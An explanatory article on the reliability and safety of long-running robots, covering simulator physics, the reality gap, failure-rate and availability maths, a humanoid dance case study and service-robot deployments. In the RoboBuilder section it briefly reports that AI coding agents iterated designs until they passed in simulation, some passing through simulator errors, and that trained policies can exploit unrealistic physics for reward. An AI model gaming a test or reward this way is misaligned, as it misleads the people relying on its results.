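# Reliability and safety of long-running robots in the real world and in simulation

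## What simulators leave out, and how reliability and safety are measured

Long-running robots do physical work for days, months or years in factories, warehouses, streets or the sea. Industrial arms have done so for decades by repeating fixed motions. Many newer robots, including humanoids and driverless cars, rely on a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings into actions. Engineers train and test much of this software in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings move and what its sensors would report. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, and a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damaging anything or injuring anyone.

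A physical robot has to be reliable, so that it keeps doing its work correctly, and safe, so that it does not harm people while doing it. Ordinary simulators leave out much of what determines both, such as worn gears, a weak battery or a child in the way. Research on testing still leans towards simulation. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on testing robots and counted 43 that dealt mainly with tests in simulation and 13 that dealt mainly with tests in the real world.

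### One cycle of a simulator

In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid, the policy acts 50 times a second. Each action is mostly a list of target joint angles. Between actions, the physics engine (the part of the simulator that computes motion) takes 20 steps of one millisecond each.

At each step, the simulator computes a motor's force from its target with a simple rule. For the velocity-controlled motor in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the rule is f = K(v′ − v), where v′ is the joint's target velocity, v its current velocity and K a fixed gain. The force is larger the further the joint is below its target velocity, and zero once it reaches it. Position-controlled motors apply the same idea to angles.

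The engine must also work out what touches what. BiGym 2.0 uses an engine called MuJoCo, which finds the position of every body, lists the contacts and then solves for the contact forces. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter of its manual on the physics, gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here v̇ stands for the accelerations of the joints and M for the robot's inertia. The term c combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation, τ is the force from motors, springs and outside pushes, and f is the force from contacts and other constraints, which Jᵀ converts into forces at the joints. Everything except f follows fairly directly from the robot's current state and the motor commands. f is hard to compute because real fingertips and shoe soles deform, stick and slip in ways that no fast program reproduces exactly. MuJoCo approximates contact by letting bodies overlap slightly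 and then pushing them apart. After finding f, the engine computes the accelerations and moves every body forward in time by a millisecond. It also computes what the robot's sensors would read.

In *mjlab*, Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe what their MuJoCo-based training software does after the physics steps. The program checks whether the attempt should end, for example because a forbidden part of the body has hit the ground or time has run out. It then computes the reward, the score that training is meant to raise. It resets any robot whose attempt has ended, and only then assembles the sensor readings for the policy's next action, adding noise and delay if the user wants them.

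A reset puts the robot and its objects back in a starting state. In *BiGym 2.0*, this takes less than half a second, including the time for the robot to settle. mjlab runs thousands of copies of a scene at once on one graphics processor, and Zakka and colleagues give a sample command that starts 4,096. One simulated hour in all of those copies adds up to about 170 days of robot time, but the simulated robots have no wear.

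The simulation cycle also differs from the real world because it can be repeated exactly. If a user reloads a saved state, the same version of MuJoCo on the same kind of computer produces an identical next state. MuJoCo also resets the state automatically and issues a warning when the computed positions or speeds become extremely large, whereas a physical robot falls if its controller goes unstable.

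### What the cycle omits

By default, simulators don't model aging. Friction, joint stiffness and motor strength keep the values the user chose at the start, however long the simulation runs. Differences like this between a simulator and the physical world are part of the reality gap when they change how a policy performs. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the gap's sources, several of which matter more the longer a robot works.

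Simulators rarely model how battery voltage sags under load and varies with the temperature and age of the cells. Because a motor's torque depends on the voltage it receives, a policy may command a quick step to recover balance that the motors can deliver on a fresh battery but not on an old one. Heat also changes how motors and sensors behave. Wear from use gradually loosens gears and alters the stiffness of joints, as explained later in the case of Figure's robots at a BMW plant.

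The surroundings change too. Floors collect debris, and grip varies from one patch to the next. Simulators tend to leave out such variation or replace it with random noise drawn from a bell curve. This noise is a poor model of dirt because independent errors average out over many readings, while a smear on a camera lens spoils every picture until somebody wipes it off. If a simulator includes people, they are usually simplified figures with preset paths and a few basic reactions. A policy trained around them can come to depend on behaviors that a real person may not share.

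Resets are probably the biggest difference between a simulated month and a real one, because a simulator restores the scene before each attempt, while a real robot starts with whatever the last attempt left behind. *Physical AI* (2026), a long survey of the field from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a robot that handles vials. If the cap slips while the robot is opening a vial, the thread may already be half undone, and moving the arm back to where it started does not screw the cap on again. If the robot restarts after losing the message that confirmed a transfer, it may repeat the transfer and double the dose.

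Simulators leave out repair for the same reason. A simulated robot returns to new condition every few seconds, so it needs no technician. A real repair can leave a machine as good as new, better or worse. After a technician removes and refits a camera, for example, the policy receives pictures from a slightly wrong angle until the camera is recalibrated.

Engineers can add some of these missing effects to a simulation. mjlab lets users delay motor commands, limit a motor's torque according to its speed, or replace the idealised motor model with a small neural network fitted to measurements from the real motor. Users can also push the robot at intervals and vary masses, joint properties and motor gains between simulated copies of the robot. This variation is the basis of domain randomisation, which the next section describes along with other methods for crossing the reality gap. Engineers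 can also train a separate model on the differences between simulated and real movements and use it to correct the simulator.

All of this requires data or computing time. A fitted motor model needs recordings from a real motor, and a model of a worn motor needs recordings from a worn one, which may take months to produce. Smaller time steps generally make the simulation more accurate but slower. Ageing is especially hard to simulate because it happens slowly, while contact happens fast and needs short time steps. Simulating 1,000 hours of work at one-millisecond steps takes 3.6 billion physics steps for a single robot. Starting some attempts with a robot that already has loose joints and a weak battery takes less computing time, but somebody must still find out how loose the joints and how weak the battery should be.

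An imperfect simulator can still be useful. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected scores in simulation and on hardware. The performance gap can be small even where the physics is wrong, if the policy tolerates the mismatch. But the gap is measured on a robot in a particular condition, so a policy that does well on a freshly calibrated machine may not do as well after six months of work.

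### Failure rate, repair time and availability

To follow a robot over those six months, engineers count failures and the time lost to each one, so they first have to decide what counts as a failure. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, leaves that decision to the reliability engineer and the customer. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, studied search-and-rescue and military robots and found that they ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on the criteria for a failure. Those robots are two decades old and their figures are no guide to current ones, but the threefold range is still a good reason to check how a study defines failure before using its results.

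Task errors, hardware failures and interventions need to be counted separately. A robot that drops a parcel and carries on has made a task error, because the result is wrong but the machine still works. A burnt-out gripper motor is a hardware failure. If a person has to walk over and help, reset or stop the robot, that is an intervention, whatever the cause.

For parts that are not repaired, NIST defines the failure rate as the rate at which surviving units fail in the next instant. If 100 gearboxes start a month of 720 running hours and two fail, the average rate for that month is 2 / (100 × 720), or about 0.000028 failures per gearbox-hour. For a machine that returns to work after each repair, NIST prefers the term "rate of occurrence of failures", though many engineers call both a failure rate.

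Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is operating time divided by the number of failures. Repair time is the time it takes to get the machine working again, and availability is the share of scheduled time in which the robot is able to work. The usual formula, which NCHRP, a US highway research programme, gives in a table of reliability terms, joins the three:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

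Suppose a robot runs for 1,000 hours and has 25 hardware failures, each of which takes two hours to repair. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is 40 hours, and its availability is 40 / (40 + 2), or 95.2%. A second robot that fails once in 400 hours but needs 20 hours of repair has the same availability. A warehouse with spare robots might prefer the second, while a hospital that can do without a robot for two hours but not for 20 might prefer the first.

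A robot's availability depends on which hours count as repair. In NASA's *Availability What is it*, inherent availability counts only the time spent fixing faults. Achieved availability adds scheduled maintenance, and a third version, usually called operational availability, also includes waiting for parts and paperwork. If each failure of the first robot also means an eight-hour wait for a technician, its availability falls to 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%, even though the robot is no less reliable. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots*, reported an average MTBF of 8 hours and availability below 50%. By the formula, this means that the average failure kept a robot out of action for longer than it had been running.

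If failures arrive at a constant rate, most machines will fail before reaching their MTBF, so it is also a poor guide to a typical lifetime. The US Department of the Army's *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007) gives the chance of running for a time t without a failure, under that assumption, as e^(−t/MTBF). At t = MTBF this is 37%, so nearly two-thirds of machines with an MTBF of 40 hours will fail before they reach 40 hours. Their chance of getting through an eight-hour shift without a failure is 82%.

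### Why one MTBF can mislead

A product's failure rate usually changes over its life. Plotted against age, it tends to look like the side view of a bathtub, high at both ends and flat in the middle. Assuming a constant rate instead makes the statistics simpler and the results easier to interpret, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

The failure rate is high at first because some units have bad parts or were poorly assembled. It falls as those units fail and are removed or repaired, typically over several weeks to a few months, according to NIST. The rate then stays flat for a long period. IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes most failures in this period to outside stresses and unexpected events. The rate climbs again as fatigue, corrosion and other slow damage build up.

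The robot with the 40-hour MTBF could have failed ten times in its first 100 hours, five times in the next 800 and ten times in the last 100.

| Period | Failures | MTBF | Chance of a failure-free eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 hours | 10 | 10 hours | 45% |
| Next 800 hours | 5 | 160 hours | 95% |
| Last 100 hours | 10 | 10 hours | 45% |
| All 1,000 hours | 25 | 40 hours | 82% |

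The overall MTBF of 40 hours does not match any part of that history. It is too low for the middle and far too high for the end, when the owner most needs to know that the robot is wearing out. A trial that stopped at hour 900 would have missed the wear-out entirely and given an MTBF of 60 hours.

A constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption for an old fleet with a long repair history. The Department of the Army points out that after years of repairs, a complex machine contains parts of many different ages, and their separate failure patterns blend into a roughly steady rate. The assumption fits a new fleet poorly, because robots that arrive together with equally young parts are likely to go through their early faults together and reach wear-out at about the same time.

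### Small errors over many steps

Hours and task steps are both measures of exposure. A benchmark commonly reports how often a policy completes one task from a clean start, while useful work may take dozens of such steps in a row. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step ruins the whole sequence, then a sequence of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Reliability engineers use the same multiplication for a machine that needs all of its parts, and sometimes call it Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

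If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time, a robot will complete a 50-step sequence about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). To complete 99% of such sequences, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.98% of the time, or fail about once in 5,000 steps. A robot that scores 98% on a benchmark may therefore still be far too unreliable to leave unattended for a day.

Recovery changes the sum. *Physical AI* adds two quantities: d, the chance that the robot detects a failed step, and r, the chance that one attempt at recovery then succeeds. A step now succeeds with probability

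p + (1 − p) × d × r

Suppose a robot completes each step at the first attempt with probability p = 0.98, detects a failure with probability d = 0.9, and recovers from a detected failure with probability r = 0.8. Each step then eventually succeeds with probability 0.9944, and 50 steps in a row succeed about 76% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% per step, with no recovery, would give only 61%. On these invented but plausible numbers, detecting and fixing most mistakes improves reliability more than halving their number. Recovery takes time, however. About 64% of runs will include at least one step that fails at first, and a robot that finishes its work by retrying may still finish too little of it in a shift.

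Assuming that steps fail independently can make the estimated success rate of a whole sequence too low or too high. If a camera is misaligned on 2% of days, and every step fails on those days but no others, each step succeeds 98% of the time on average, and so does the whole sequence, because the failures all fall on the same days. Wear can make the estimate too high. Steps that succeeded 98% of the time in the trial may succeed 95% of the time a few months later, and a 50-step sequence would then succeed less than 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Counting on recovery also assumes that the first failure did no damage that the robot overlooked.

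### Reliability and safety

These measures concern whether the robot does its job, while safety concerns harm. Assessing safety starts with hazards, the possible sources of harm, which exist whether or not anything has broken.

Picture a delivery robot in a hospital corridor that makes a protective stop, an automatic halt, whenever something comes too close. Its scanner mistakes reflections from the polished floor for people, so it halts thirty times in a shift and a nurse has to restart it each time. By any count of interventions this robot is hopeless, and it hurts nobody. (The halt is harmless because the robot has wheels. A robot on two legs may fall over when its motors lose power.)

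An industrial arm that swings a steel part through the same arc for ten years without missing a cycle has a very high MTBF. Even when working exactly as its designers intended, it can kill a worker who steps into the arc. IEEE makes the same point more generally, stating that a highly reliable system is still unsafe if its normal operation exposes people to dangerous energy. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) states that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

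Some reliability engineers think this goes a little too far. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an article by an engineer with more than thirty years in the field, accepts that either property can exist without the other, but argues that reliable operations are still safer because they have fewer stops, restarts and surprises. The argument has some force for robots, because every intervention brings a person within reach of the machine, often while it is in an odd position and nobody is sure what it will do next. The risk is small for the nurse in the corridor, but may be considerable for a technician who climbs into a cell to free a jammed arm.

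Reliability also directly affects safety in one part of the machine, the safety function. This is the part of the control system meant to keep risk low, and engineers design and test it to a stated reliability. If the scanner that triggers a protective stop fails without warning, the robot will keep working, perhaps perfectly, but nothing will stop it when someone walks up.

In other cases, more reliability may not improve safety. The Department of the Army gives the example of a two-part system with a 97.5% chance of surviving ten hours. Adding an identical backup raises the chance to 99.94%, but doubles the number of component failures that need repair, from 2,500 to 5,000 per million hours. Such a backup in the industrial arm's drive would make the arm more certain to finish its swing, even if a worker were in the way. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper on accidents in complex systems,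 therefore favours using simpler designs, interlocks and other alternatives to redundancy to remove the hazard or make it much less likely. For the arm, that could be a fence with a gate that cuts the power when it opens.

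## A humanoid trained in simulation and run on hardware

The Unitree G1 EDU is a commercial humanoid that weighs about 35 kg and has 29 motorised joints. In *From Festival Video to the Stage*, Shehata (2026) trained one in simulation to perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance. The dance is hard for a robot because the arms stay overhead, raising the centre of mass, and the dancer often stands on one leg. The original routine lasts 43 seconds, and the longest performance lasted 9.7 minutes. Even the longest performance was short compared with a factory shift, but the study records in unusual detail what went wrong in moving from simulation to the real robot.

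### From a video to a policy

Shehata started from a public instructional video of a professional dancer. One program estimated the dancer's pose in each of 1,032 frames, and another converted the poses into joint angles that the robot could reach. The result, called the reference motion, looked right but did not account for balance, so the policy had to learn to follow it without letting the robot fall.

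Shehata trained the policy with the motion-tracking method from *BeyondMimic* (Truong, Liao and colleagues, 2025). The simulator ran 2,048 copies of the robot at once, with 200 physics steps and 50 policy actions per simulated second. The reward was higher the more closely the body matched the reference motion in position, orientation and speed, and lower for jerky actions. Each attempt began at a random point in the dance and lasted at most ten seconds. Training ran on one consumer graphics card and took several nights from scratch. The policy could perform only the dance it had trained on, so every change to the choreography required retraining, which took about two hours.

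After training, Shehata exported the policy and replayed it in MuJoCo, a second simulator, through the same control code that runs on the robot. The robot then danced under a crane that could catch it, and moved to the open floor only after a clean run. Shehata avoided the weak-battery problem by running no trials with the battery below 30–40%, but did not solve it.

### Results on the robot

Shehata made eleven versions of the policy, each with one intended change. The table shows the six most informative. A simulated attempt counts as a success if the robot lasts ten seconds without straying too far from the reference.

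| Version | Main change | Success in simulation | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | First policy | 98.3% | Fell after about ten seconds, in at least three runs |
| v2 | Corrected domain randomisation | 98.5% | Finished twice on a foam mat, with a person steadying it |
| v3 | Simulated position drift | 97.6% | Danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds |
| v5 | Smaller leg movements | 99.7% | Finished three runs out of three, but fell at the abrupt ending |
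| v6 | New ending | 99.7% | Finished, stood still and switched to walking |
| v10 | Longer routine | 99.7% | Danced unaided for 9.7 minutes |

The simulated scores were a poor guide to these results. If v1 lasts ten seconds 98.3% of the time and failures are independent, it should get through 43 seconds about 93% of the time. The real robot fell in every recorded run. v3 had the lowest simulated score of the six and was clearly better on the floor than v1 or v2. (A later section looks at experiments on when simulated scores do predict real ones.)

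There were few hardware trials. Three successes in three runs give a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the success rate, where the method used to compute the interval covers the true value 95% of the time. Most other versions have only one or two recorded runs. The trial log lists no falls for v5, but somebody had to catch the robot at the routine's abrupt original ending, which counts as an intervention under the definitions in the previous section. Shehata does not claim a success rate, only changes in kind, from falling within seconds to finishing the routine, and the trials support that claim.

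### How random settings reached the real robot

Some of the early falls came from the file that carried the policy to the robot. A policy of this type outputs a number for each joint, and the robot's software has to turn it into a force. *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, the documentation for a similar policy on another humanoid, gives the conversion:

target angle = default angle + action × scale

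torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

The same action therefore produces a different movement if the default angle, stiffness or damping changes. Shehata's export program stored the neural network together with 11 configuration entries, including the default pose and the stiffness and damping of every joint. When the dance began, the robot's software read these values and applied them to the motors. Other robots use the same arrangement. According to Asimov's firmware documentation, swapping the policy file automatically changes its robot's stiffness, damping and standing pose.

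During training, the simulator deliberately randomised some of the same settings. From v2 onwards it scaled stiffness and damping by up to 20% either way and shifted the default joint angles by up to 0.02 radians, or about one degree. If an export program reads its settings from the running simulation, it can save these random values as the real robot's configuration. Shehata traced the instability to this kind of leak. Shehata does not disclose which settings were wrong or exactly what triggered the fault, but stiffness, damping and default pose are the obvious candidates because the simulator randomised them and the file contained them.

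The effect could be large. One of the stiffness settings for the dancing robot's legs is about 99 newton-metres per radian. When a joint with that setting is 0.1 radians short of its target, the motor should apply 9.9 newton-metres of torque. If the setting were 20% too low on one leg and 20% too high on the other, the motors would apply 7.9 and 11.9 newton-metres. Shehata's robot trembled, veered and fell, and each new export of the same policy made it unstable in a different way, as would be expected if each export used a new set of random numbers.

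The software accepted the file because it contained the right network and each setting was a number of the right type in the right place. A stiffness of 119 looks as valid as one of 99 unless somebody compares it with the intended value. Training scores couldn't reveal the fault either, because the file was exported after training. Shehata reports that the defective files failed only on the physical robot.

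This is a little surprising, since the policy had trained with varied settings and should have tolerated some error. Perhaps the real robot already differed from the simulated one, and the wrong settings pushed the total difference beyond what the policy could handle. Shehata did not test this explanation.

Shehata changed the export program to prevent the leak and wrote a check that detects a corrupted file without running the robot. A repair program can restore the correct settings in seconds while keeping the trained network, and another check detects files with no settings. The export step in NVIDIA's *G1 Whole-Body Tracker* runs without a simulator, which also prevents the leak because there is no randomised robot from which to copy settings by mistake.

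The fault would be easy to misdiagnose in a robot that has been in service for a long time. A robot that starts trembling after a software update looks much like one with a loose gear, so a technician could replace several good parts before anyone examined the file.

### Position drift and easier choreography

The G1 estimates its position from its joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. The estimate drifts, so a policy that follows it closely will step sideways to correct an error that does not exist. Ordinary simulated noise does not prepare a policy for drift, because the noise averages out.

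For v3, Shehata also added a constant error of up to 15 cm to the position estimate in each simulated attempt, with similar errors in orientation and speed. The policy learned to rely less on the position estimate. In simulation it strayed about 53 cm from the reference position, compared with 13 cm before, and its reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4. But on the robot it drifted less than v2 and danced for 22 seconds without help.

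The drift training probably helped, but some of v3's improvement over v2 may have come from the floor or the file. v2 danced on foam, which later turned out to reliably make the robot fall, while v3 danced on a hard floor. Shehata also used checked and repaired files only from v3 onwards, so v2's file may have contained random settings.

Later versions lost this training by accident, because Shehata switched off the constant errors to export v3 and did not switch them back on. During the 9.7-minute performances in October 2026, the robot briefly lost its balance several times, moved back a few centimetres at each recovery, and finished about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier. Shehata suspects that the calibration of the joints or the inertial sensor had changed, but has not confirmed it.

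The biggest practical gains came from changing the dance. Shehata kept the arm movements, which make Awa Odori recognisable, but reduced the leg movements to 30–50% of their original size and stopped the robot from travelling across the floor. Shehata also added an ending in which the robot returns to its opening pose and stands still. The robot had previously fallen when the walking controller took over, because it was still moving and the controller uses much stiffer joints and a different pose. Each edit took about ten lines of code and two hours of retraining. Shehata then repeated the steady part of the dance 16 times to produce the 9.7-minute version.

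These edits made the task easier, which is sensible for a stage show, but a warehouse robot has less freedom to leave out the difficult part of its job. There is no accepted measure of how much of the dance the edits preserved, and Shehata suggests asking Awa Odori practitioners to judge.

### Where the reality gap came from

**Actuators.** Simulators often assume that a motor delivers the requested torque immediately. Real motors and gears respond late, have some play and barely move for very small commands. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, manufacturers' control software can also filter or limit commands in ways that outside engineers can't see. A simulation that starts with the policy already in control also leaves out the takeover of the motors. On the G1, an outside program can take over only after the robot has gone limp. Shehata reduced the limp period to between 45 and 141 milliseconds,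 during which the knees sagged by three to five degrees. In an earlier attempt, the ankles were too soft after the takeover and the robot slowly collapsed.

**Contact and friction.** Shehata trained the dance on rigid simulated ground, with friction that varied between attempts. The robot consistently fell on foam, which gives way under the foot. Shehata has not yet tried varying the softness of the simulated floor, which is an obvious remedy.

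**Delay.** At 50 actions a second, a 20-millisecond delay makes each action arrive one full step late. The robot developer Menlo built delays into its simulator for its robot's motor commands, sensor readings and internal data connection, modelled from measurements. Shehata's published list of randomised settings does not include delay.

Sensors can also be slightly misaligned. With the manufacturer's help, Shehata reduced an error in the G1's measured sideways tilt from 0.47 to 0.08 degrees. Another robot persistently drifts as it walks, and the main suspected cause is that somebody edited its joint zero points by hand. Maintenance can therefore create a new mismatch between the robot and the simulator.

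### Measuring the real robot

The most direct way to reduce these differences is system identification: measuring properties of the real robot, such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay, and adjusting the simulator until the simulated robot moves like the real one. For example, when Shehata fitted heavier hands, v6 could still finish the dance but was barely stable, so v7 trained with an extra 0.45 kg on each simulated wrist.

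In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested how much such measurements matter. They gave AI coding agents a stock of toy-brick parts and motors and asked them to design small robots that could cross obstacles such as steps, gaps and ropes. The robots had no sensors and ran a timed list of motor commands. The researchers then built the designs that passed in simulation and ran them on a real course.

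The first simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears slid out of contact. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 5.5 then asked the researchers for bench measurements and compared videos of the real runs with the simulation. One measurement showed that a type of connecting pin held only 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, not the 24.5 assumed before. The agent also added effects missing from the simulator, including falling battery voltage, slipping gears and joints that peel apart under load.

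Of the 86 new designs that passed in the improved simulator, 57 (66%) succeeded on the real course. The success rate was 77% on the easiest level and 42% on the hardest. These rates are somewhat generous, since a design needed only one success in up to three tries.

One in three of the new designs failed, even though the improved simulator had correctly predicted nine of the ten filmed runs that the agent had set aside for checking. One likely reason is that the agents kept changing a design until it passed in the simulator, so some designs will have passed because of a remaining simulator error. Similarly, a policy trained in simulation can earn a high reward by exploiting unrealistic physics.

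For the two easier levels, Nehme and colleagues returned each of the 18 failures to the agent that had designed the robot, along with video of the real attempts. The agent could make a small correction to its simulator only if the correction made the failed design fail in simulation too. In one case, spoked wheels had crossed a simulated ridge but spun against the real one. The agent lowered the friction between plastic and ridge from 0.39 to 0.30, reproduced the failure, and designed a new drive that worked.

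One round of this fixed 13 of the 18 failures and raised the real success rate on these levels from 73% to 93%. The redesigned robots ran on the same courses, so the result shows how well the process repairs known failures but gives little evidence of whether the next new design would work. Nehme and colleagues also did not separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from that of simply watching the video and redesigning the robot.

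Sometimes no choice of parameters is enough because the simulator's equations are wrong. A neural network called a learned actuator model can replace the simulator's motor equation. It predicts torque from recent commands and movements, so it can reproduce delay and friction without a separate formula for each. A residual model can correct the simulator's errors in other parts of the physics. Aljalbout and colleagues describe one for the forces on a fast-flying drone and another for the bending of a soft robotic arm.

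### Training for a range of robots

Domain randomisation needs less exact measurement. The simulator draws new values for friction, mass and other settings from chosen ranges, and training looks for a policy that does well on average. If π is the policy, ξ the simulator's parameters and p(ξ) the distribution from which they come, the aim is

π* = arg max_π E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ]

Here J(π, ξ) is the expected return, the average total reward from running policy π under parameters ξ, usually with later rewards counting for less. E is the average over all the parameters the simulator might draw, and π* is the policy with the highest average return.

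Shehata varied ground friction from 0.3 to 1.2 and the mass of each body part by up to 15%, and pushed the simulated robot every three to six seconds. Wider ranges are not always better. An intermediate version with larger shifts in joint angle and centre of mass performed worse, and Shehata discarded it.

A simple invented example shows what wear can do. Suppose the policy is a single number, a, which sets how hard the robot pushes sideways against the floor as a fraction of its weight. The foot slips if a is greater than the friction coefficient μ. The robot scores a if the foot holds, since a harder push moves it faster, and −1 if it slips. Training draws μ evenly from 0.6 to 1.0. For any push between those values, the expected score is

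a × (1.0 − a)/0.4 − (a − 0.6)/0.4

The first fraction is the chance that the foot holds, and the second is the chance that it slips. The score falls as a rises above 0.6, and any push below 0.6 is needlessly slow, so the best policy is a = 0.6. The robot never slips with new soles and μ = 0.8, but it slips at every step once wear has lowered μ to 0.5.

| Training range for μ | Best push | Score with new soles (μ = 0.8) | Score with worn soles (μ = 0.5) |
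|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 0.3 to 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The wider range protects the worn robot but halves the speed of the new one. With the narrow range, the score stays at 0.6 until μ drops below 0.6 and then falls straight to −1, so a manager who watched only the robot's performance would see nothing wrong until it slipped.

A robot can score well on average and still fail within its training range. If slipping scored 0 instead of −1, the best push for the wider range would be 0.6 again, and the robot would slip in a third of its training conditions. The reward therefore has to reflect both how bad a fall is and how useful the work is.

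OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to turn a block in 2018 and to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019, made domain randomisation widely known. For the cube, OpenAI widened the randomisation ranges automatically as the policy improved. Researchers have since used domain randomisation for four-legged robots on rough ground and for drones that beat human champions in races. By 2026 Shehata could train a whole-body humanoid policy on a single consumer graphics card.

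A policy can also adjust while it runs. In rapid motor adaptation, the training program reads the true values of properties such as friction and mass directly from the simulation. A network learns to summarise them, and the policy learns to choose actions based on the summary. On the real robot, where these values are unknown, the software estimates the summary from recent sensor readings and actions. In the friction example, the robot could push at 0.6 on new soles and ease off as they wore down. The networks stay fixed, so engineers can test this behaviour before release, but it is dependable only in conditions similar to those in training.

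### Should a policy keep learning after release?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that adjustment of this kind is not enough. In their view, a policy should keep learning after release if it still receives a reliable reward signal and its surroundings are too complex to master in advance. Wear is one of their reasons. An industrial arm may seem to face the same task every day, but its joints slowly degrade and its accuracy drifts. (The later section on Figure's robots at BMW describes how such wear develops.)

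The researchers demonstrate the problem using a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright. Friction in its joint grows over time, as if it were rusting. One program kept learning throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, while the researchers saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the program that kept learning. On the rusting pendulum, these copies got worse because they had not learned to apply enough torque. Results were similar across 30 repetitions.

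The experiment clearly shows the danger of a frozen policy, but its conditions favour continued learning. The frozen copies had not trained on a range of friction values, so the experiment does not compare continued learning with domain randomisation. The reward was always available and correct, and because the pendulum was simulated, thousands of bad swings could not harm anyone.

Behdin and colleagues also give two commercial software examples. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, updates its policy every 1.5 to 2 hours from users' reactions, and users accepted 28% more of its suggestions after this training. Lyft used continued learning to match drivers with passengers and earned more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. These are good results, but trying out actions is more dangerous on a humanoid, which may fall on someone if it tries a bad step, than in Cursor Tab,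 where a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion.

The main argument for a fixed policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly, list the ways it fails and establish its limits before release. Behdin and colleagues argue that the robot and its surroundings will change anyway, so a fixed policy either becomes less safe or needs people to intervene. They have a point, since the results of tests on a new robot become less reliable once its joints have loosened.

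Even so, the robot should not necessarily update its own policy. Shehata tested new policies with the robot under a crane before running them on the open floor, and changing the policy every two hours would leave little time for that. Continued learning also relies on the robot's own sensors to judge success. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt the learning signal, which is a serious problem if the robot is learning in order to adapt to wear. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case learning goes wrong. On a legged robot, the fallback would have to take over before the robot lost its balance.

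Engineers can instead learn from failures without experimenting on the working robot. In *Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025), a robot records what it saw and did when a task went wrong, and software creates many similar scenes in simulation and retrains the robot's model on them. The simulated scenes are needed because one failure is too little data for a large neural network, and deliberately causing more in an open environment could damage the robot or its surroundings. The method deals with wrong predictions about what an action will achieve, such as whether an object will end up inside a box. It does not correct errors in the simulator, so if a joint wore down, engineers would have to measure it and update the simulator before retraining could help.

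For robots that work near people, retraining the policy off the robot and testing each new version is the better default on present evidence. The robot will run an outdated policy for a while, but its operators will know which version they tested. Learning during operation is easier to justify for decisions where mistakes do little harm, such as where to grip a parcel, if the policy cannot change the force and speed limits.

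## Service robots and an underwater vehicle left to work for weeks

Shehata's humanoid never danced for ten minutes at a stretch, and its main problem was falling. Robots that work for weeks mostly stop for more ordinary reasons, such as a program that hangs, a flat battery or a visitor who presses the wrong button. Detailed records of these stoppages are scarce. In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues suspect that companies keep their records private for commercial reasons. Most public records come from research projects, including those behind the STRANDS indoor robots, a university tour guide called TritonBot and a deep-sea vehicle called Sentry.

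These machines mostly used conventional navigation software instead of policies trained in simulation. But a robot with a learned policy also needs batteries, a network connection and dozens of supporting programs, and most of the faults below could stop it just as easily.

### STRANDS in offices and a care home

STRANDS, a research project of the 2010s, put mobile robots to work in offices and a care home, with jobs such as security patrols and guiding people. The robots ran for a total of 104 days over four deployments. Staniaszek and colleagues report that this total came from 43 runs, the longest of which lasted 28 days without interruption.

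The project measured a robot's total system lifetime, the time it was available to work autonomously. It also measured the autonomy percentage, the share of that lifetime the robot spent performing tasks. Time spent idle but ready counts toward the lifetime and lowers the autonomy percentage.

The average run lasted 2.4 days, or 1.8 days without the 28-day record, so the record is a poor guide to how long the robots usually lasted. The totals do not separate breakdowns from stops the researchers planned, so the average is not a mean time between failures (MTBF). If half the runs ended on schedule, the MTBF would be nearly five days.

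When a STRANDS robot got stuck and could not free itself, its navigation software sent a request for human help. This works well in a building full of people, but it makes "uninterrupted" operation harder to define, because a passer-by who moves a chair out of the way has intervened even though few people would say the robot had broken down.

Total distance or total hours can be even less informative about endurance. The CoBots, a team of robots in a university office building, travelled more than 1,000 km, but in 3,100 deployments averaging about 25 minutes each. STRANDS and the robotics company Willow Garage both aimed for unbroken operation. Willow Garage's longest run was 13 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (Kunze, Hawes and colleagues, 2018).

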